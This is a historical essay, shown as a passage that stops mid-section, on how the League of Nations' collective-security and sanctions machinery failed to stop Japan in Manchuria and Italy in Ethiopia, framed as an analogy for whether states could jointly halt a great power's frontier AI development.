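# The League of Nations' failures over Manchuria and Abyssinia, and what they imply for halting frontier AI

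## The League, the two invasions and the question for AI

The League of Nations, which existed from January 1920 to April 1946, was an organisation of governments whose main purpose was to prevent war between its members. Between 1931 and 1936 two of its leading members, Japan and Italy, conquered territory belonging to two other members, China and Ethiopia. The League condemned both conquests, and its members cut off part of their trade with Italy, but it stopped neither conquest.

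The victors of the First World War put the League's founding treaty, the 26-article Covenant, at the start of their peace treaties with the defeated states. In Article 10, its central promise, members undertook to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence (UN Geneva, *Covenant of the League of Nations*). Article 11 made any war or threat of war, however distant, the business of the whole League.

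Such an arrangement is usually called collective security, in which members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. It differs from an alliance, whose members combine against an outsider they can usually name in advance, because nobody knows beforehand who the attacker will be, and it may well be one of the signatories. The hope is that a government considering war will weigh the combined strength of all the members, instead of only its neighbour's, and decide against it. This works only if the government believes that states with no stake in the quarrel will accept some sacrifice to join in.

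In April 1935, France complained to the League about German rearmament. In a note reproduced in a chronology of that year on ibiblio, an online archive, the French government asked whether collective security was worth continuing if breaking a treaty brought "no consequences other than moral reprobation" and impunity encouraged the treaty-breaker to do it again. Six months later Italian troops crossed into Ethiopia, and France was one of the governments that had to decide what consequences Italy would face.

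### The Council, the Assembly and who belonged

Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The Council was much smaller and met far more often. The U.S. State Department's annotated *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* counts 107 Council sessions between 1920 and 1939. A League handbook held by the National Library of Scotland records that most of the Council's extraordinary sessions took place because a member had asked for one over an international crisis, sometimes at very short notice.

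Great powers held permanent seats on the Council. The Assembly elected other members to temporary seats, of which there were four at first and ten by the end of 1933. The drafters intended the permanent seats for the five principal victors of the war: the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. The United States never took its seat, as Milestone Documents' *Covenant of the League of Nations* notes, and Germany became the fifth permanent member when it joined the League in 1926.

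Japan and Italy therefore both sat, by right, on the body that would have to deal with them. Decisions of the Council or the Assembly ordinarily needed the agreement of every member present, so an accused member could block them. But when either body reported on the merits of a dispute under Article 15, the votes of the parties did not count, and even a great power could not veto the report. Enforcement depended on the members' own governments, because the League had no army or customs service. Article 16 required those governments to cut economic ties with a member that went to war in breach of its promises. The strongest governments mattered most, and if one of them became the attacker, the League had to restrain a powerful state with one fewer strong government to help.

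| State | Member of the League | Permanent Council seat |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1920 to the end | Yes |
| France | 1920 to the end | Yes |
| Italy | 1920 to December 1939 (notice given December 1937) | Yes |
| Japan | 1920 to March 1935 (notice given March 1933) | Yes |
| Germany | September 1926 to October 1935 (notice given October 1933) | Yes |
| Soviet Union | September 1934 to December 1939 | Yes |
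| United States | Never | Never taken up |
| China | From July 1920 | No |
| Ethiopia | From September 1923 | No |

Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so the table has two dates for the departures of Italy, Japan and Germany. (The Soviet Union gave no notice; the League expelled it in December 1939 for attacking Finland.) Japan announced its withdrawal in 1933 but remained a member until the spring of 1935. Germany stopped taking part as soon as it gave notice, but it formally remained a member until about two weeks after Italy invaded Ethiopia.

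The United States never joined the League, and its separate peace treaty with Germany in 1921 provided that neither the Covenant nor any League action would bind it without its express consent. The Soviet Union was also outside the League when Japan invaded Manchuria. These were probably the two states whose help would have mattered most in that region. By the time of the Ethiopian war, the Soviet Union had joined the League and Japan had left.

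The League's membership figures are more flattering. *Essential Facts about the League of Nations*, the League's own handbook (League of Nations, 1936), gives 58 member states at the end of 1935, up from 42 at the first Assembly in 1920. The handbook also describes universality as one of the League's essential features, but a footnote on the page before lists the United States, Germany and Japan among the non-members.

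### Manchuria, September 1931 to March 1933

On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway outside Mukden (now Shenyang) in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. EBSCO states that officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's force in the region, staged it as a pretext; the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* reports this only as a suspicion that some people held. Japanese troops blamed the Chinese, seized several strategic points within days, and controlled the whole region by early 1932. China appealed for help abroad. Fighting spread to Shanghai, and the Japanese set up a nominally independent state, Manchukuo, in the conquered provinces. A League commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton concluded that Japan's operations were not legitimate self-defence and that the new regime disregarded the wishes of its inhabitants. In January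 1933, while the League was considering the report, Japanese forces advanced into the neighbouring province of Jehol. On 24 February the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count, and its delegates walked out. Japan kept Manchuria and, on 27 March, gave notice that it was leaving the League, citing "an irreconcilable divergence of views" over how to keep the peace.

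The Assembly gave its verdict seventeen months after the explosion, but some observers reached theirs much sooner. An American government account, ibiblio's *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*, quotes a telegram that Nelson Johnson, the United States Minister to China, sent on 22 September 1931, four days after the explosion. He thought the operation had been planned long before, found no sign that minor officers had acted on their own, and wrote that it "must fall within any definition of war". Johnson may have been wrong about who planned it, since mid-level officers are still usually suspected of a part, but he readily recognised it as an attack.

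### How Ethiopia came to be a member

Ethiopia, which Europeans then usually called Abyssinia, was one of the few African states that had kept its independence. Italy had claimed a protectorate over it based on an ambiguous treaty clause, gone to war over the claim and lost badly at the Battle of Adwa in 1896. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed among themselves to preserve Ethiopia's integrity, while reserving their own interests in case the country fell apart.

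A state in that position was an unlikely candidate for the League. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, an article in the journal *Humanity*, reports that American planners at the end of the First World War assumed Abyssinia had no place in it. Ras Tafari, the regent who later became Emperor Haile Selassie, nonetheless applied on 1 August 1923. He saw membership as confirmation of Ethiopia's standing and as protection against the empires around it. He also wanted better access to weapons, which reached landlocked Ethiopia through territory that Europeans controlled.

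Some of the objections to admitting Ethiopia were genuine. The League asked applicants, among other standard questions, whether they had a stable government and settled frontiers, governed themselves, and kept their international obligations. Slave-raiding was still widespread in Ethiopia, and the subcommittee that examined the case could not establish how far the central government's power reached into the remoter provinces. The British Foreign Office wanted the application turned down, but its instructions did not reach its delegate, Robert Cecil, in time. Italy also opposed admission at first, then changed its mind, partly because it needed French support in the crisis over the Greek island of Corfu. Ethiopia promised to work to suppress slavery, observe international rules on arms imports, and consider any Council recommendations about these obligations. The Assembly admitted it unanimously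 on 28 September 1923, with Italy, which would invade Ethiopia twelve years later, voting in favour.

For a while Ethiopia's membership of the League seemed worth having. In 1926 the British and Italian governments agreed to support each other's demands on Ethiopia. Britain wanted a dam on Lake Tana, and Italy wanted a railway and a zone of exclusive economic influence. Ras Tafari complained to the League. Both governments then had to deny that they meant to put pressure on Ethiopia, members of the British Parliament asked critical questions, and the agreement lost its political use. This was a real success for a weak state, but it didn't require any League member to do more than explain itself.

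### Walwal and the Italian conquest, December 1934 to May 1936

Walwal was an oasis in the Ogaden, in south-eastern Ethiopia, where Italy had built a fort in 1930 well beyond the frontier described in its treaty with Ethiopia. A large Ethiopian force arrived there in November 1934 and clashed with the garrison on 5 December. Nobody has established who started the fighting, which killed roughly a hundred Ethiopians and thirty to fifty men on the Italian side. Italy demanded an apology and compensation. Ethiopia appealed to the League on 3 January 1935 and again on 17 March, by which time Italy had begun to mobilise. The two governments agreed to arbitration, but Ethiopia wanted the arbitrators to deal with the frontier and Italy wanted them to consider only the fighting. In early September the arbitrators cleared both sides of blame. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935. Four days later the Council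 found that Italy had broken the Covenant. The Assembly then agreed by fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining, according to TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*. Economic sanctions began on 18 November. By the spring Italian forces had overrun most of the country, and on 5 May 1936 they took the capital, Addis Ababa.

The clash at Walwal probably did not cause the war. On 28 September 1934, ten weeks before it, the American ambassador in Rome, Breckinridge Long, reported rumours of an Italian campaign against Ethiopia and told Washington he was convinced that unusual preparations were under way. The next day, Italy and Ethiopia issued a joint statement renouncing aggression against each other. According to ibiblio's *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia 1935-1936*, by February 1935 Long was describing arms factories around Milan working day and night, troops moving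 after dark, and a plan to use 200,000 or 300,000 men, far more than a dispute over an oasis would seem to require. If Long was right, Italy had little interest in settling the quarrel that the arbitrators spent the summer on.

All of this made Ethiopia a clearer test of the League than Manchuria, where the crisis had begun with a mysterious explosion that had to be investigated. In Ethiopia, an army crossed a border after months of public warning, both states were members, and the victim had already tried appeals and arbitration. Ethiopia was also the kind of country collective security was supposed to help. It was too weak to hold off a great power alone, and it was a member largely because it hoped it would not have to. If the League failed to protect Ethiopia, other small states could reasonably ask whether membership would protect them.

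Ethiopia's standing in the League had been weak in one respect since 1923. The *Humanity* article describes the country as admitted "on credit", with the formal tests in effect waived and an expectation that the League would help it to reform. The legal historian Rose Parfitt, whose work the article discusses, goes further and argues that the special pledges on slavery and arms marked Ethiopia as less than fully sovereign. Italy later exploited the idea that Ethiopia needed outside supervision. This was a poor legal defence of the invasion, because the Covenant has no second class of member and Article 10 protects all members equally, but it may have been more useful to governments looking for an excuse.

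### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and compute means the specialised chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI systems. Some proposals call for states to agree to halt frontier AI. Suppose a group of states decided it was too dangerous to build and made such an agreement, but a great power refused to join or broke its word. The others would be in roughly the same position as the League's members in 1931 and again in 1935. They would have to put pressure on a state that could retaliate, and whose goodwill some of them wanted for other reasons, before it finished what they were trying to prevent. Could several states together stop a great power from building frontier AI?

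## How Article 16 was supposed to work and how it became optional

Article 16 required League members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its promises, at once and without waiting for a vote. By the end of 1925 the leading European governments had agreed to read this as a duty that each member could fit to its own circumstances, although the wording of the article had not changed.

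### From dispute to breach

The League of Nations Covenant required members to wait before going to war, but it did not outlaw war. Under Article 12, members with a serious dispute agreed to take it to arbitrators, a court or the Council, and not to go to war until three months after the decision. The Council had six months to report, so a government that followed the procedure might have to wait nine months.

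Under Article 13, members promised to carry out the decisions of arbitrators or judges and not to attack a state that complied with them. Other disputes went to the Council under Article 15. If every Council member apart from the parties agreed on a report, nobody could lawfully go to war with a state that followed its recommendations. If even one of them dissented, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice", including war once the three months were up. A single friend on the Council could therefore make a legal war possible. War could also be legal if the Council found that a dispute lay within one state's domestic jurisdiction, because it could then make no recommendation.

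Article 16 applied when a member chose to "resort to war in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15". This automatically counted as an act of war against every other member. The others undertook "immediately" to end all trade and financial relations with the attacker, to forbid their nationals to deal with its nationals, and to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of any other country, "whether a Member of the League or not". The last duty was ambitious because members could close their own ports by law, but to stop a non-member's merchants they would probably have had to stop its ships.

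The Council had a duty to recommend what military forces each government should contribute, but governments could decline. Members also promised to share the losses that sanctions caused, to support one another against retaliation and to let co-operating troops cross their territory. The Council could expel the offender if all its other members agreed.

### Why Articles 10 and 11 could not do the job

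Article 16 does not mention Article 10, which contained the League's central promise to preserve every member's territory. When a member faced aggression, Article 10 required the Council only to "advise" on how the others should meet their obligation. A state could therefore break that promise without triggering sanctions, unless it had also resorted to war.

Article 11 was much quicker to use. Any member could have a Council meeting called "forthwith", and the Council could take any action it thought "wise and effectual" without first establishing that anyone had broken the Covenant. But the Council's decisions under Article 11 had to be unanimous, and unlike Article 15, it made no exception for the votes of the parties. Article 4 also gave a member without a Council seat the right to sit as a full member while the Council discussed matters affecting its interests. The accused state therefore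 had a vote and could defeat any decision against it, as Japan did in 1931.

Requiring the consent of both sides makes some sense if the purpose of Article 11 was conciliation, since a settlement needs both to agree. But the article was poorly suited to dealing with a government that had already sent its army.

| Article | What it provided | Could the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Council advice on protecting a member's territory | Yes |
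| 11 | Any "wise and effectual" action to keep the peace | Yes |
| 15 | A report on the merits of a dispute | No |
| 16, economic part | An immediate end to trade and finance | No vote required |
| 16, military part | A recommendation on forces | Governments could decline it anyway |

### The wartime blockade as the model

Nobody had tried anything like Article 16 in peacetime. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article Amos Taylor wrote soon after the Locarno treaties of 1925, found no precedent for it in international law. The closest was the "pacific blockade", a blockade without a war, which strong states had generally used against weak ones. The evidence that economic pressure could hurt a great power came from the Allied blockade of Germany and Austria-Hungary in the First World War.

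The historian Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022), which Thomas Coffey reviewed for the CIA's *Intelligence in Public Media*, describes how that blockade worked. Britain had great leverage because London financed 60 per cent of trade and handled two-thirds of maritime insurance, and Britain operated 70 per cent of the world's telegraph cables. Even so, officials struggled to prove that a particular cargo was going to the enemy. A single sale of Brazilian manganese ore to the German firm Krupp could involve seven other parties in six countries. The Ministry of Blockade eventually gave up tracing each shipment. It estimated what each neutral country had consumed before the war, assumed that any imports above that amount were going to Germany or its allies, and blocked them.

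The blockades killed 300,000 to 400,000 civilians in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and left governments with a lasting fear of economic isolation. Their military effect is harder to judge. German war production was higher in July to September 1918, after four years of blockade, than in any earlier year, and the German offensive that spring had nearly won the war. The League's planners drew on a slow wartime campaign that the world's largest navy had enforced, partly by rationing neutral countries' imports, and hoped Article 16 would achieve a similar result without fighting.

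### The resolutions of 1921

Members began to worry about Article 16 almost as soon as they had to consider applying it. The Scandinavian governments wanted the Council to be able to excuse a member for whom sanctions "might entail serious danger". Sweden feared that a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its economic interests there. Switzerland, where fifteen of every hundred people were foreigners, objected that a ban on dealings between nationals would start an economic war inside the country.

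In 1921 the Council appointed an International Blockade Commission to work out how to apply Article 16, and the League asked member states to send the commission what they had learned from blockading Germany. The commission's eight members came from Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Cuba, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, so Italy and Japan helped to design the system they would later test.

The main argument was over who should decide that a member had broken the Covenant. According to Taylor, Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide and to order members to act, and Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to leave the decision to each state. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state be free to judge for itself. Britain and Robert Cecil, who was then representing South Africa, supported this position, though Cecil thought members would be morally bound to act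 together once the Council told them the duty had arisen. The Japanese delegate wanted to protect each state's sovereign right to decide but also to centralise the decision in the Council.

The Assembly settled the matter on 4 October 1921 in nineteen resolutions, reprinted by a New Zealand newspaper in December 1935 (Papers Past, *Economic Sanctions*). The fourth resolution made it each member's duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred, and therefore whether its obligations under Article 16 applied. Under the same resolution, members could not neglect those obligations without breaking the treaty.

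Other resolutions replaced the immediate and total break with pressure in stages. Governments might begin by withdrawing their heads of mission and perhaps keep their consuls. The Council would recommend a joint plan and a starting date. The Blockade Commission had wanted the Council to fix the date, but the Assembly did not agree. Some members could postpone their measures if this helped the common plan or reduced their losses. If the pressure had to continue, members could make it more severe, but they should cut off civilian food supplies only when other measures were clearly inadequate. A naval blockade "may become advisable" in special circumstances.

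Much of this was sensible. Few governments could have stopped all trade overnight even if they had wanted to. France, for example, needed special legislation for most bans on imports and exports. Under the last resolution, the Council was to press governments to prepare such laws in advance. A sanctions plan that members could carry out was arguably worth more than an unworkable total embargo.

The Assembly meant the resolutions to be temporary, until formal amendments to the Covenant came into force. One amendment would have had the Council state its opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the attacker or the victim. According to the U.S. State Department, the amendments were still awaiting ratification when the League ended. The temporary resolutions therefore remained in place, and newspapers were reprinting them as the governing text when members applied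 sanctions to Italy.

### Article 10 in 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924

The next dispute was over Article 10, whose guarantee Canada had disliked from the beginning. In 1923 the Assembly voted on a resolution to interpret it more narrowly. The Council would take account of each member's geographical situation, and each member's own constitutional authorities would decide how far it had to use its forces. Only Persia voted against the resolution, but that was enough to defeat it because the vote had to be unanimous. The legal position stayed the same, but small states now knew that many other members read the guarantee narrowly. A New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand approved of the Greek delegate's remark that, if great powers read the Covenant more narrowly than small ones, it was better to know at once. He warned that a text people overvalued could bring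 "bitter and cruel disappointment when it is applied".

The Geneva Protocol of 1924 was an attempt to reverse the trend. Beneš told the Assembly that a state could still escape its obligations by ignoring the Council's recommendations or by counting on the Council failing to agree. The Protocol would make arbitration compulsory and oblige its signatories to apply sanctions once the Council called for them. If fighting broke out, a state that had refused arbitration or ignored an award would be presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise.

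David Hunter Miller, an American lawyer who had helped draft the Covenant, doubted that this test would work. In his book on the Protocol, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, he pointed out that each side would dispute the facts behind the presumption, and that the Council could not both hold a proper hearing and reach a unanimous verdict "at once". He expected the Council to order an armistice instead, whose terms it could set by a two-thirds majority. The exception was a case in which a great power openly defied the Council, where no definition of an aggressor would be needed.

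Seventeen countries had signed the 1924 Geneva Protocol by March 1925, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 March 1925*). France was the only great power among them. Britain and its self-governing Dominions refused. The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925) contains the Dominions' replies. New Zealand complained that the League had drafted a momentous document in three weeks. South Africa objected to taking on obligations in quarrels that hardly concerned it.

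Many of these replies mentioned the absence of the United States. Canada gave it as a reason for rejecting automatic sanctions, which would be especially awkward for a country bordering the United States. Australia wanted to know Washington's real opinion before the empire settled its policy. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, Austen Chamberlain, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Council in March 1925 that economic sanctions might have been a weapon of incalculable power, but that the existence of powerful economies outside the League had transformed the situation.

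Because the United States stayed out of the League, it could become an outside supplier, a state that an embargo does not bind and that can replace the embargoed goods. League members would then lose their trade while the attacker kept its imports. Enforcing Article 16 against non-members could prevent this, but the work would fall mainly on the British navy, which would have to interfere with American ships. Britain had strong reasons to avoid that quarrel. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 March 1925*, Chamberlain told the Commons that Americans would probably see the Protocol as a possible cause of war, and that Britain would need larger forces to carry it out.

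In November 1919 the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee had already proposed a reservation that would have let citizens of a covenant-breaking state who lived in the United States go on trading. So the United States might have left a gap in the embargo even if it had been a member.

### The assurance to Germany at Locarno

In October 1925 Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy agreed at Locarno on a treaty guaranteeing Germany's western frontiers. It would come into force only when Germany joined the League, and Germany was worried about Article 16. If the League imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, Germany might have to take part or let foreign troops cross its territory, and then face Soviet retaliation with the very small army the peace treaty had left it.

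The other governments answered with a collective note, which accompanies the *Final Protocol of the Locarno Conference, 1925*. They wrote that they could not speak for the League, but that in their interpretation each member had to co-operate "loyally and effectively" against aggression to an extent that was "compatible with its military situation" and took its geographical position into account.

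The wording came almost directly from the Geneva Protocol, where similar language had qualified much stricter obligations. At Locarno the governments kept the qualification but dropped the stricter obligations. This was a reasonable concession to a disarmed country between France and the Soviet Union. But the wording was general enough to cover other countries too, and almost any government could find something in its military or geographical position that made sanctions inconvenient. In May 1936 the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Britain would abide by the Locarno interpretation (*Locarno Treaty*, Nelson Evening Mail, 1936).

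### War without a declaration

Governments could also avoid Article 16 without reinterpreting it, because its trigger was a resort to "war", not an attack or a use of force. Lawyers of the period treated war as a legal condition that could be absent even when soldiers were shooting at one another. A government could therefore bombard a port or occupy a province and call it a reprisal or a police operation.

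The Geneva Protocol used the same phrase, and Miller considered whether it covered violence that produced no formal state of war, perhaps because the victim had not resisted. He was inclined to think it did, but admitted that the wording could be read the other way. His example of a doubtful case was Corfu, the Greek island that the Italian fleet bombarded in 1923 after Italian officers were murdered in Greece. The bombardment killed several people, but Miller thought it debatable whether even "hostilities" had broken out.

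The 1921 resolutions made this easier to exploit. They provided that an attacker's action did not by itself create a state of war, but only entitled other members to declare one. If neither the attacker nor the victim declared war, each member could decide for itself that the fighting was not yet war and continue trading. Neither Japan nor China declared war over Manchuria. Italy did not declare war when it invaded Ethiopia either, but the Council still found that it had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant. The lack of a declaration was therefore useful mainly to governments that already wanted a reason not to act.

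### Were automatic sanctions ever credible?

The threat of Article 16 did seem to work in the 1920s, which gives some support to those who blame the reinterpretations. When Yugoslav troops entered Albania in 1921, the British Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, asked for a Council meeting to agree on measures under the article. The CIA review credits the fear of economic pressure with restraining both Yugoslavia and Greece. Such a threat depends on what the attacker expects, and from 1921 onwards League members repeatedly said in public that they wanted more room to decide.

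But Yugoslavia and Greece were small states, and the Greek episode came in 1925, four years after members had given themselves the right to judge each breach. Even these weaker rules were evidently enough to frighten a weak country. In its reply on the Protocol that year, the Irish Free State said members could probably enforce sanctions against a small aggressor whom everyone condemned, but that sanctions were "quite powerless" to stop a great power from oppressing a small one. New Zealand's Prime Minister, William Massey, thought the Protocol could only work "in minor issues between small nations".

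No great power tested Article 16 in the 21 months before the 1921 resolutions, so nobody can know how members would have behaved under the original reading. But members asked for exemptions before anyone had asked them to impose a sanction, which suggests that they were unwilling to make large sacrifices from the start and that the resolutions mostly recorded this. America's absence from the League made the sacrifices larger and sanctions less likely to succeed, however Article 16 was worded.

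The view that automatic sanctions were never credible against a great power therefore seems to me hard to dispute, but it does not make the reinterpretations harmless. Under the original text, a government that kept trading with an aggressor would have had to break the treaty openly. After 1921 it could say that it saw no breach, and after 1925 it could also cite its military situation or geographical position. These changes made it easier to refuse, but governments could still choose to act. In October 1935 some fifty governments, each entitled to judge for itself, found that Italy had broken the Covenant.

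## Why Japan faced no sanctions over Manchuria

On 10 September 1931 Robert Cecil, a British delegate and one of the League's founders, told the Assembly that war had hardly ever seemed less likely (quoted in Christopher Thorne, *Viscount Cecil, the Government and the Far Eastern Crisis of 1931*, 1971). Eight days later the Kwantung Army began its conquest of Manchuria. The League eventually condemned the conquest but never asked its members to stop trading with Japan.

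### Mukden and the appeal under Article 11

The Kwantung Army could present its first attacks in Manchuria as protection of Japanese property because Japan already held a railway there and legally kept troops in the region. After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan had taken over a Russian lease on the Kwantung territory, at the southern tip of Manchuria, and a railway running north from it. It kept soldiers in the territory and along the railway. The explosion on the railway outside Mukden did so little damage that the next train got through. According to *Peace or sovereignty* (Myrup, 2026), the army planned the explosion without official orders from Tokyo, and about 500 civilians died when Japanese troops took the city.

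China appealed to the Council on 21 September under Article 11, which gave Japan a veto. The next day Cecil reminded the Council that in 1925 it had told Greece to take its troops out of Bulgaria, and he wanted to follow that precedent. The British Cabinet approved an attempt to get the troops in Manchuria back behind a fixed line. But on 25 September Cecil agreed with the Japanese delegate that the dispute was primarily a matter for China and Japan. Thorne found no instructions from London that would explain the change. Alfred Zimmern, who wrote a history of the League in the 1930s, thought the League lost its chance at that meeting.

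On 28 September the Japanese delegate, Kenkichi Yoshizawa, assured the Council that there would never be any question of a military occupation of Manchuria. Two days later the Council unanimously noted Japan's promise to withdraw its troops to the railway zone as soon as its nationals were safe. The Council set no deadline, so Japan could decide when its nationals were safe.

Japanese aircraft bombed the town of Chinchow on 8 October, and the Council met again the following week. Papers Past's *League Council* reports that Alfred Sze, the Chinese delegate, argued that if the League could not prevent such attacks, there was no point in calling its planned disarmament conference, since every state would conclude that it had to rely on its own forces.

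This time the Council drafted a resolution with a deadline. Japan was to start withdrawing at once and finish before the Council's next meeting on 16 November, according to the text printed in the League of Nations' journal (1931). China would protect Japanese residents while foreign representatives observed, and the two governments would negotiate their other disputes after the withdrawal. Japan wanted an agreement on the principles of its relations with China before it withdrew. On 24 October thirteen members voted for the resolution and Japan voted against it. Papers Past's *No Agreement* explains that Japan's vote left the resolution with no legal value.

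On 21 November, while its army was still advancing, Japan proposed that the League send a commission of inquiry. China had asked for a neutral commission in September. The Council agreed on 10 December, but it barred the commission from interfering with either side's military arrangements. Japan also reserved the right to act against "bandits", a word it used freely for Chinese resistance. Cecil's ally Philip Noel-Baker was nonetheless sure that the Japanese "would never dare to continue fighting" once the commission was on its way.

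| Diplomacy | What the Japanese army did next |
|---|---|
| 30 September 1931: Japan accepts a resolution noting its promise to withdraw | Bombed Chinchow on 8 October |
| 24 October 1931: thirteen Council members vote for withdrawal by 16 November | Captured Tsitsihar, in the north, on 19 November |
| 10 December 1931: Japan promises not to aggravate the situation | Captured Chinchow on 3 January 1932 and Harbin in February |
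| 6 December 1932: a special Assembly meets to discuss the inquiry's report | Captured Shanhaikwan, on the Great Wall, on 3 January 1933 |
| 24 February 1933: the Assembly condemns the conquest | Overran the province of Jehol in little more than a week |

### The Lytton Commission

Lytton's commission had five members, from Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the United States. The Europeans sailed on 3 February 1932, and the commission went to Japan and China before it reached Manchuria on 20 April. Manchukuo's new government at first refused to admit the Chinese official attached to the commission. Japanese or Manchukuo officials introduced most of the local delegations that met the commission, although it managed to arrange many interviews itself.

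The Lytton Commission's report, the League of Nations' *Situation in Manchuria* (1932), came out on 1 October. The commission thought that both countries had legitimate grievances. China's boycotts of Japanese goods had involved many illegal acts, and long delays in settling disputes had tested Japan's patience. But the commission rejected Japan's claim to have exhausted every peaceful means of settling some 300 outstanding cases. It concluded that Japan's military operations on the night of the explosion "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". According to Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute*, it allowed that the officers on the spot might have believed they were acting in self-defence. This was generous, since those officers had probably staged the attack themselves.

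The Lytton Commission was firmer about Manchukuo. It found that Japanese officials and officers had organised the independence movement, that the Japanese army had made it possible, and that Japanese advisers controlled the resulting government. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quotes its conclusion that no "genuine and spontaneous independence movement" had created the regime.

Lytton recommended that Manchuria govern itself under Chinese sovereignty. He rejected both keeping Manchukuo and simply returning to the position before September 1931, because that position had caused the quarrel. China's central government would control Manchuria's foreign relations, customs, post office and salt tax, and appoint at least its first chief executive. Foreign advisers, many of them Japanese, would help run Manchuria. A special police force would replace all other armed forces there. Japan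 would keep its economic interests, and China would try to suppress organised boycotts.

All of this depended on Japan's consent, and the commission did not suggest what the League might do if Japan refused. Japan recognised Manchukuo on 15 September, after the commissioners had signed the report but before it was published. In its official reply, the Japanese Government complained that the commissioners had ignored "unimpeachable sources", such as its own representatives, and trusted obscure ones.

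### The vote of February 1933

China had meanwhile got around the Japanese veto by invoking Article 15, which allowed the League to report against Japan without Japan's agreement. It invoked this article and Article 10 on 29 January 1932, after fighting had spread to Shanghai, and on 12 February it used its right to transfer the dispute to the Assembly. But the Assembly waited for Lytton's report, and then tried for several more months to get the two sides to negotiate.

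The Assembly finally voted on 24 February 1933. It adopted the Lytton report's historical chapters as its own and recommended that Japanese troops withdraw to the railway zone and that Manchuria become self-governing under Chinese sovereignty. Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* counts 42 votes in favour and one, Japan's, against. Siam abstained, and thirteen members, including Ethiopia, did not vote. Before the vote, the Lithuanian foreign minister reminded delegates of Vilna, which a Polish general had seized from his country in 1920. The League had tried to get it back, then let the matter drop, and Poland still held it.

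In a second resolution that day, the League of Nations (1933) set up a committee to help governments act together. Members also declared that they would avoid "any isolated action". This was sensible if they were planning joint measures, but it gave any reluctant government a good reason to wait for the rest. The United States broadly endorsed the Assembly's report and sent a non-voting representative to the committee. The Soviet Union declined to take part.

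### Two weeks of an arms embargo

Britain briefly tried one form of economic pressure. On 27 February 1933 the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that the government would issue no new licences for arms exports to the Far East. The embargo covered China as well as Japan, and manufacturers could complete existing contracts. According to Papers Past's *Arms Supply Embargo*, Simon wanted Britain to stay good friends with both countries.

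Although Britain had voted three days earlier for a report that blamed Japan alone for events since the explosion, Simon told the Commons that the Japanese army's conduct was nothing like a foreign invasion, because Japan had exceptional rights in parts of the territory. The Spectator's parliamentary correspondent (*Parliament*, 1933) was unconvinced by Simon's argument that an impartial report required an impartial policy. He thought the House had received the speech fairly well mainly because Simon promised Britain would not be dragged into a war.

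The embargo applied to both countries but was unlikely to affect them equally. The Chinese legation in London protested that it would help Japan, which was already much better armed. Figures in Hansard (1933) support this. Between 1 and 27 February, just before the announcement, the government licensed twenty rifles and more than six million cartridges for China and nothing for Japan. The embargo also left British companies free to have their aircraft built in Japan under licence.

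Simon hoped other countries would join Britain's arms embargo, but when Britain raised the subject in the League's new committee, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia called it premature. Congress had refused President Hoover the power to ban arms exports. Simon told the Commons that, as far as he knew, no other country required a government licence to export arms. Britain gave up its embargo after about two weeks. Hansard's *Arms (Export Licences)* (1933) records a licence for Japan on 15 March and another, for 150 machine-guns, on 24 March.

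### Was it legally a war?

Sanctions under Article 16 applied only if a member had resorted to war, and the League never formally found that Japan had done so. China and Japan did not declare war or even break off diplomatic relations. In its report, the Assembly came close to finding that Japan had resorted to war. It used Lytton's phrase "war in disguise", stated that Japan had seized a large part of China by force, and cited Articles 10 and 12. But it avoided the finding itself, and described the case as unusual because Japan had extensive rights in Manchuria and already kept troops there.

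This explains how governments avoided their obligations better than it explains why they wanted to. China immediately accepted the Assembly's unanimous report, and under Article 15 that made war against China unlawful. Japan's army went on to occupy Jehol, an area about the size of England and Wales, which gave members a fairly clear breach of the Covenant to act on if they had wanted one.

### The United States, the Soviet Union and the Depression

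An embargo without the United States would have left Japan with its best market, since Americans bought most of its raw silk, which was its largest export. President Hoover ruled out any sanction except non-recognition, the refusal to accept the conquest as lawful. The historian Armin Rappaport, whom Thorne quotes, thought the Japanese could easily see that any belligerence from Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, was "a mere façade".

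Some people at the time believed that the United States wanted to join in sanctions. In February 1932 an American supporter of the League, who had just talked to Stimson, telegraphed to London that the British were obstructing Washington's wish to do so. Thorne regards this as wishful thinking. Hoover, relying largely on Cecil's account of the crisis, later suggested in his memoirs that the Europeans had made sanctions impossible.

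American membership of the League might not have changed much. Hugh Wilson, the American Minister in Switzerland, thought that his country "would have recoiled even farther from the obligations of the Covenant". Membership would have given the United States a legal duty to act, but Britain and France already had that duty and did not fulfil it.

The Soviet Union bordered Manchuria and part-owned a railway across its north, so it had reasons to oppose the conquest. But it also had a long frontier to defend against the Kwantung Army. It told the League it would support any action intended to bring a quick and just settlement, but refused to sit on the committee that might have proposed one.

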